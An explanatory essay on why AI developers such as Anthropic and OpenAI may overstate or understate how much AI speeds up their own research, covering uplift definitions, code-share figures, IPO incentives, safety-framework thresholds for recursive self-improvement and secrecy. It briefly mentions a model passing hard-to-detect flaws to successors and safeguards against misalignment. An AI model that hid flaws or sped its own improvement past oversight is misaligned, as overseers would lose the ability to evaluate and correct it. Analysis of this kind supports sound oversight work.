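# Why AI developers may overstate or understate how much AI speeds up their own research

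## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up a developer's research?

Companies that develop large AI models now use them to help build new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish figures on how much the models help, such as the share of new code that AI wrote, the hours that AI programs worked, and how many times faster staff believe they have become. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) trace the interest in such figures to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some researchers see the beginnings of that in today's AI companies, while others think using AI in research is about as dramatic as switching from paper to spreadsheets.

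Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and developing their own successors. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point but might do so sooner than most institutions are ready for. A figure for how much AI speeds up research today is therefore a clue to how close a developer is. The figure is hard to interpret because a developer may have reasons to want it high and reasons to want it low, and because "AI speeds up our research" has several meanings, which can give very different numbers for the same company in the same month.

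### What AI research consists of

Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and they divide most of it between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, make sense of unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep the run from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, modelled the list on O\*NET, the catalogue of jobs and tasks that economists use to study automation in the American economy.

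AI researchers work in a loop. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train a model, writes code to try it on a small scale, waits for time on the specialised chips that the whole company shares, looks at the result, and then drops the idea or tries it on a larger scale. In interviews with Epoch AI, researchers described coming up with hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow. AI helps most with implementation, so it speeds up the slower of these two steps more.

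AI helps mainly through agents, which are programs built on a language model that take a task in ordinary words and work at it alone, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who run several agents at once. A November follow-up with the same title estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

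According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This may explain part of the rise in the success rate, because people who learn what agents are good at will give them more of those tasks, and the rate will go up even if the models haven't improved.

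People still do most of the choosing. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and the researchers who worked on its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described ideas that had grown out of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Anyone estimating how much AI contributed has to decide who gets the credit for an idea like that, which is hard to do.

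### A comparison with a world that nobody observes

Uplift is how much more work people get done with AI assistance than without it, expressed as a multiple, so 2x means they get twice as much done. Nobody can observe both amounts for the same people over the same period. Anthropic's researchers, for example, did their work this year with Claude, so nobody can observe how much they would have done without it.

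Comparing with the past instead does not solve this problem, because other things change too. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were using agents far more by then, but they also had much more computing power, as OpenAI noted. The extra computing power alone would have let them run more experiments. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

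The usual remedy in medicine is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a small one, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

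Both sides of the pilot's comparison were observed, but its baseline is an older model rather than no AI. It is therefore evidence about how much better one model is than another on one well-defined task, not about uplift over unaided work. It also leaves out the parts of research that have no fixed score, such as deciding whether the script was worth speeding up. Applying the method to a whole company would mean taking AI away from a random half of the staff for months, which is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

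### Four meanings of uplift

Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their research can mean different things. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and its judgement of the risks. This one gave a figure of 4x for staff productivity uplift but explained little about what that meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research complained that the claim could be close to harmless or very alarming depending on the definition, and he distinguished four possible meanings.

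**Serial labour acceleration** is the strictest of them. Suppose the company could make every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings, reading, thinking and coding, but only if they gave up AI or went back to the AI of 2020. Its serial labour acceleration is the X at which it would be equally productive either way. At 4x, AI would be as good as giving everyone four hours for each hour they now work, with no loss of quality and no burnout.

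**Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times larger, rather than faster, the staff would have to be to match the benefit of the AI, assuming the new people were as skilled and as familiar with the company as the present ones. A given multiple of staff is worth much less than the same multiple of speed. Four times as many people have to coordinate, and they cannot speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

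**Current work acceleration** asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

**The share of work done by AI** is a fraction, not a speed. The most familiar example is the share of code that a model wrote.

A made-up week shows how these come apart. A researcher works 40 hours, of which coding takes 40%, or 16 hours. The other 24 go on planning, meetings, reading and studying results. AI makes her coding five times faster and changes nothing else. The 16 hours shrink to 3.2, so the week's work now takes 27.2 hours, which is 68% of the time, and the speedup is 1/0.68, or about 1.5x. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

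1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.4, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67x, however large *s* becomes. Even if she could get perfect code instantly and for free, she would still have 24 hours of other work.

If she does the same mix of tasks as before, her current work acceleration and serial labour acceleration are both about 1.5x. But she now has 12.8 spare hours. Suppose she spends them directing agents to tidy a backlog of old code, also at five times her former speed. The tidying would have taken 64 hours by hand, so everything she did that week would have taken 104 hours without AI, and her current work acceleration is 2.6x. She would never have spent 64 hours of her own time on that backlog, so the tidying is worth less to her than 64 hours of work. Her serial labour acceleration is therefore lower than 2.6x, by an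 amount that can't be calculated from a record of her hours.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise. The uplift is enormous if the fixes are counted as four years of labour, but much smaller, though surely not zero, if they are valued at what the company would have paid for them. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, it tried to exclude such work by asking about their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about 4x.

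### Why "AI writes 90% of the code" is not a tenfold speedup

The share of work is the easiest of the four to measure and to misread. If AI writes nine lines in ten, the researcher is not necessarily ten times as fast.

In a hypothetical case, AI writes the routine 90% of her lines of code, which used to take 10 of her 16 coding hours. The hard 10% still takes her 6 hours, and she spends 3 more explaining to the agent what she wants and checking its work. Her coding time falls from 16 hours to 9 and her week from 40 hours to 33, a speedup of 1.2x. More favorable numbers would give a larger speedup, but her 24 hours of other work keep it below 1.67x however much of the code AI writes.

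Anthropic's own figures vary widely depending on what they measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Staff estimated their uplift at about 4x, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x.

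Hours of agent time can also be mistaken for research output. In September OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. But Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for every day that human researchers worked.

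Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more careful measure of share. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects. By this index Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Mint reported in *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. That is a large change in who does the work, but calculating how much faster the work goes would also require knowing how long those tasks used to take and how much they mattered.

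### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

A developer that knew its serial labour acceleration exactly would still not know how much faster its models were improving. Overall AI progress, the rate at which a developer's models improve, depends on computing power as well as on people's work. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. If researchers write experiments twice as fast but have the same number of chips, the experiments queue. The researchers can pick better experiments or make them use less computing power, so the extra speed still helps, but overall progress less than doubles in speed.

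The second reason is that some of the improvement from one model to the next comes from using more computing power in the training run, and faster staff don't speed up that part. Greenblatt combined the two effects and estimated that a serial labour acceleration of 4x would make overall progress only about 1.75x as fast. His earlier *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* made the general point that a fivefold acceleration of labour need not make research five times faster.

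Speeding up one task can also move the bottleneck to another. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing so much code, human code review became the bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and it cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its figures on agent use.

### An achievement and a hazard

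This matters outside the companies mainly for safety reasons. Developers treat uplift as a measure of danger as well as efficiency, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems with each new model. They do so in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic judges the risk from automated research partly by whether overall progress has doubled, which is why Greenblatt was so interested in a loosely defined 4x figure.

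The Mythos Preview system card used the 4x figure in assessing whether the company was nearing a danger threshold. Two months later, *When AI builds itself* used a staff estimate of about 4x as part of its evidence for how far Claude had come. The developer therefore measures the same quantity both to show progress and to assess danger, which may push the published figures up, down, or in different directions for different readers.

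## What does a developer gain by reporting a large speedup?

Anthropic published some of its most striking figures on AI-assisted research while it was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Most of the form is a prospectus that describes the company's business, finances and risks to possible buyers.

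Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. It filed the public version of the S-1, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

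OpenAI also filed a draft confidentially in June, and Saini and Wang reported that it expected to go public by early 2027. OpenAI's draft was still confidential when Anthropic published its own, so the public can read only what Anthropic told investors about AI-assisted research.

### The claims and their definitions

Anthropic's records attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production software in May 2026. In a footnote to the June essay, Anthropic explained that its leaders had publicly cited 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. It called the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

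Anthropic used two different baselines for the eightfold rise in code per engineer. In the opening of the essay it compared the present with 2021–2025, but in the body it compared the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should be higher and the multiple smaller. The two multiples can't both be exactly eight, though both may round to it.

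The largest multiple in the essay, about 52x, comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In a footnote, Anthropic said that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warned against reading it as a speedup of real training. It recommended using the figure only to compare models with one another, or with a person, on that task.

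Google made a similar claim about code much earlier. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on a results call that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later raised the figure to 50% and then to 75%. Google had been listed for twenty years by October 2024, so it had no IPO to promote, although it was still addressing investors. Its percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies count different things.

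Anthropic raised both of its code figures in the prospectus. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The June essay had given 8x for the second quarter. Code per engineer may have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, but the two figures may also measure different things. The June figure describes the "typical" engineer and counts merged code, while the October figure is an average, which a few people running very large numbers of agents could pull up. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in the prospectus or explain how much of Claude's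 code reached production without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that third parties had not verified several of its operating metrics.

People tend to drop the definitions behind a figure when they repeat it. Anthropic qualified its figures in the essay, partly in the main text and partly in footnotes, but The Information wrote that Claude was "now writing 80% of Anthropic's code". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that talk of recursive self-improvement had "erupted on social media" after the essay. A developer can therefore qualify a figure carefully and still benefit when others repeat it without the qualifications.

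### Investors

A share is worth what buyers expect the company to earn in future, and Anthropic will need to earn a great deal. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so anyone who bought the shares had to believe that revenue would keep growing quickly for years.

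AI-assisted research gives investors a reason to believe that a developer's lead will grow. Suppose two developers start level and one improves its models 25% faster than the other. After a year it has made fifteen months' worth of the other's progress, so it is three months ahead. If better models then speed up its research further, the lead widens by more than three months in the second year. Anthropic made this argument in its prospectus, writing that the computing power it spends on using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". It also credited this internal use with what it calls compute multipliers, advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, and described these as one of its greatest structural advantages.

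Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of its business plan. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. He also thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practice. If he is right, a few months' lead in model quality is worth a lot of revenue, and investors have good reason to care about research speed.

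Optimism can earn a company more money in an IPO by raising the share price. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so each extra dollar on the price brought the company roughly $956 million before fees. It charged $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78.

No evidence shows how much of that price, if any, came from the speedup figures. In October some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. They seem to have cared at least as much about revenue and costs as how Anthropic writes its code. But some investors pay more directly for the idea of self-improvement. The Information reported in June that Recursive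 Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to use AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million, and that Inherent, which also pursues recursive self-improvement, had raised $50 million.

### Customers

Anthropic sells Claude Code, the coding agent that its engineers use and that it credits with transforming its own work. Other software companies can therefore take a figure for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes as a sign of what they might get for their money. AI News Today, a trade publication cited by Infobae, made the same point about the 90% figure. OpenAI is in the same position with Codex, and Google also sells coding tools.

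Anthropic also told investors that, since April 2026, its staff's monthly use of Claude would have cost more at customer prices than the company spent on personnel. This monthly total grew more than 250-fold between January and September. A figure like this makes it seem normal for a company to spend more on AI than on people. But Anthropic doesn't pay customer prices for its own model, and it left stock-based pay out of the personnel costs.

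Anthropic has plenty of room to sell more to its existing customers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend under $75 a month on average. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its own sales and operations teams also use several agents at once to do work that would otherwise need larger teams. It would like these customers to use Claude in the same way.

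Anthropic supported this with its revenue, which in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while the number of employees had grown a little more than fivefold. According to Barron's, in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. But revenue per employee can also rise because more people want to buy Claude, even if each employee gets no more done than before.

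### Recruits and staff who hold shares

Reporting a large speedup could help a developer recruit researchers, who may want to work where the models are best and where agents do the dull parts of the job. There is little evidence on this. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported that Anthropic's founders described its mission, not its research speed, as what helps it attract talented people. The best sign that recursive self-improvement attracts researchers as a subject is a conference on it that OpenAI sponsored in San Francisco in May, which drew people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

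The financial interest of existing shareholders is much easier to document. Anthropic let its employees, apart from the founders, sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other existing holders had to wait up to 180 days. Some of the evidence for Anthropic's speedup comes from asking its research staff how much more they get done, and those who own shares have a stake in what investors believe about the company. This doesn't mean the staff exaggerated. A later section examines their estimates.

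The founders own much more. Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* with Marina Favaro, held about 242 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, his holding was worth up to about $20 billion. Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the IPO. At the final price, that would have brought each of them about $280 million, but it was only about 1.4% of their holding.

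The founders had to keep the rest of their shares for up to a year, so they have a reason to want a high price in November 2027 as well as in November 2026. If an exaggeration came to light in between, they would lose far more than they made from the first sale. They have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who plans to give away most of his fortune still has a reason to want it to be large, but a different one from someone who plans to spend it.

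### Policymakers

A developer also gains influence if governments believe that AI research is speeding up. Public benchmarks can't show what happens inside a company, as Anthropic pointed out in the June essay, so companies' own figures are among the main evidence governments have. Governments listen to a company that supplies these figures, and probably give it some say in the rules.

Anthropic has sought that role openly. In May its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, released a research agenda that reported "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research, and a month later it published the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was first to report the agenda, along with Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. When the essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted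 the reasoning behind it, that the best thing to do is "to socialize the concept". In the essay, Anthropic promised to organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies.

This kind of influence isn't purely commercial, and it might not benefit the developer. A government that takes the figures seriously could respond with rules that burden the developer heavily.

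### Promise and risk in the same prospectus

Anthropic described AI-assisted research to investors as both an advantage and a danger. The dangers appear among the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, a list that every company going public has to provide. One is that a model might pass on flaws to the models it helps build, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Another is that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* described this warning more broadly, as a risk that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than safety measures.

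After describing these risks, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy was designed to monitor and reduce them, and that its investments in safety would let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude than we do today". An investor who reads this learns that AI could speed up research much more than it already has, and that Anthropic expects to manage the consequences.

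Readers disagreed about how much weight the filing gave to risk. CBS News emphasised that nearly a third of it was about risks. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played the danger down quite a lot, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary engineering problems. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many kinds of risk when they go public. Long lists also help protect a company from lawsuits, so the number of pages is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

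### Companies that flatter their figures before going public

Accounting researchers have looked for signs that companies make their figures look better before selling shares. The best-known study, *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* by Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), compared reported profits with cash taken in at American companies that went public in the 1980s and early 1990s.

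Profit and cash differ for legitimate reasons. If a company sells a machine in December and the customer pays in March, the company counts the sale in December. Accountants call such differences accruals. Managers have some freedom in setting them. For example, they estimate how many customers will never pay, and a manager who wants a good year can make optimistic estimates. Teoh, Welch and Wong estimated what accruals would be normal for each company, given its industry and sales growth, and treated the excess as a sign of how aggressively managers had used this freedom. They sorted the companies into four groups by their excess accruals in the year of the IPO and followed their share prices.

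Over the next three years, the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20 percentage points less to shareholders than the most conservative quarter. The researchers attributed this to buyers taking the flattering profits at face value, paying too much, and losing money when later results disappointed them.

Ball and Shivakumar (2008) disputed this in *Earnings quality at initial public offerings*, arguing that raising a large amount of cash changes a company's working capital in ways that the method can misclassify as manipulation. They also found that British companies going public reported more conservatively, which they put down to closer scrutiny from auditors, regulators and the press. Even if the 1998 result is right, it is a statistical pattern across many companies and does not prove that any one of them meant to mislead.

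The comparison with speedup figures holds in some respects. Anthropic chose its own definitions, knew much more than its buyers, and stood to gain most from a flattering figure when the sale took place. It also had more freedom than the managers in the study, because accounting standards govern profits and auditors check them, but no standard defines a code contribution.

But profits differ from code figures in two important ways. A company that counts next year's profit this year will have less to report next year, so an inflated profit tends to correct itself, whereas if Anthropic had overstated how much code Claude writes, it would not have to report a lower figure later to make up for it. Investors also base prices on profits directly, and nobody knows how much weight they give to code per engineer. The study is therefore a good reason to expect pressure on Anthropic's figures before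 an IPO, but its 20 points are not an estimate of how far anyone has inflated a speedup.

### Warnings that may also advertise

The June essay would be a strange advertisement. In it, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers did too in a way everyone could verify. The next day, Fortune (2026) remarked that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public, although Anthropic had asked only for the option of one.

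Anthropic also included evidence that weakened its own case. In one test, it deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This selection favored the models. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A company interested only in marketing would probably have left out the second result, though Anthropic did put it in a footnote.

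Critics respond that a developer who warns about its product's power is also claiming that the product is powerful. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay "marketing gold". A TheStreet writer in the Miami Herald observed that Anthropic's safety message and its "growth machine" ran on the same schedule. The State of Brand made the most specific objection, that Anthropic gave up nothing by promising to pause. The company would have to act only after its rivals had verifiably slowed down, and the systems for verifying that did not exist, so the promise could not restrict it before or during the IPO.

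The essay's timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. Anthropic raised private money in May, filed a draft in June, published its prospectus in October and listed in November, so almost anything it published from May onwards would have appeared close to one of these events. The essay also repeated in more detail what the Anthropic Institute had already put in its May agenda, but Anthropic raised money that month too, so this doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

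The point about cost is stronger. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals did. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a few weeks earlier, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Delaying a profitable model while competitors press ahead would be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than either statement.

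Even a completely sincere developer would feel pressure to report large figures. Someone who believes that recursive self-improvement is close, and wants governments to prepare for it, has as much reason to choose a striking number as someone who wants to sell shares. But both also need people to believe them, which may be why Anthropic reported a more cautious 80% in June, although its leaders had already said 90%.

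## What does a developer gain by reporting a small speedup?

A developer that reports a large speedup may have to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with a research-automation threshold, and each promises stronger safeguards once AI contributes that much to AI research. A developer whose estimate stays below its threshold doesn't have to add them. Each developer set its own threshold and decides when it has crossed it.

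### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for "AI self-improvement", High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an agent that does a research scientist's job at a superhuman level. The other is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

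OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework, but on 1 September it still used the April 2025 wording to rate GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's threshold has changed several times. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, a hard judgement that a later section examines, and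 the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of gains in one year, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A developer that doubled its rate of progress would therefore make a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity.

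Google DeepMind also has two levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind did not put a number on "substantially", so it has more room for judgement than Anthropic.

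*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's fivefold threshold comes too late, because a developer could make about three years' worth of progress before it had to act. If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the 2024 speed is two and a half years' worth, and progress made while research was speeding up to that rate would add more. OpenAI also has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to tell when two of them are equivalent, so a developer that wanted to avoid declaring Critical could argue about either for a long time.

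Anthropic's definition is more precise, but Anthropic can edit it. On 8 July 2026 it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in that case AI might only be making up for a slowdown from other causes. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it with the change. The change also narrowed the threshold a week before 15 July, and Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of that date.

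### What a developer must do after crossing

For a model rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only one duty, meeting its High standard of security. A High rating in biology also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in cybersecurity requires both, plus safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. A High rating in any area can also oblige OpenAI to report on its safeguards against misalignment if the model can work alone for long periods.

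The duty at Critical is much heavier. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it had not specified any when it published the framework. On paper, declaring Critical would stop work for as long as it took to write a standard and then meet it. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable high-risk model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to admit this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

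Anthropic's duties consist mostly of projects. It must

- fund ambitious research into security against the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, from its staff and from its models;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous behaviour;
- test its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders to whom it pays rewards for finding weaknesses;
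- publish reports on all of this, with at least one independent expert reviewing them.

These take money and skilled people away from building models, but none of them stops the company from training the next one.

Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to resist theft by well-resourced attackers and controls that would prevent even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. It says it cannot commit to adopting these measures on its own.

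OpenAI has described the burdens a threshold can bring, though for cybersecurity rather than AI research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the model activity being monitored. It also described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a company that stops for six weeks can lose much of its lead.

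### Secrets and alarm

A developer that explains a speedup tells its rivals what works. For example, if it revealed that one change in training had produced most of a year's gain, a competitor could try the same change immediately.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its data and staff but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in his statement in ETV Bharat that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that giving rivals a roadmap would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

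Secrecy gives a developer a reason to be vague, which isn't quite the same as a reason to report a small number. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the speedup while hiding what caused it. But vagueness can still leave readers with too low an estimate. In the August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. When the speedup is near a threshold, a developer that gives only a range leaves out how near it is, which is what matters most.

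A developer that reports a small speedup may also avoid alarming the public. After Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed its threshold, the Financial Times reported new safety fears on the eve of the company's stock-market debut. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Investors still paid more than the price range that Anthropic had first proposed, but the alarm might matter more to lawmakers.

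### Regulation, and what manufacturers did with their profits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejected a complete pause in AI development but called for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally, if they judged the risks unacceptable. A developer under such a law would have a strong reason to measure its research speed in whatever way kept it below the limit. Amodei's proposal is also evidence that fear of regulation does not dominate at Anthropic, though the evidence is weaker because a limit would bind its rivals too.

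American manufacturers have been in a similar position. Companies that suffer from foreign competition can ask the government for import relief, such as higher tariffs or tighter quotas. The United States International Trade Commission investigates these requests and considers, among other factors, how profitable the industry is. A company that wants relief therefore has a reason to look less profitable than it is.

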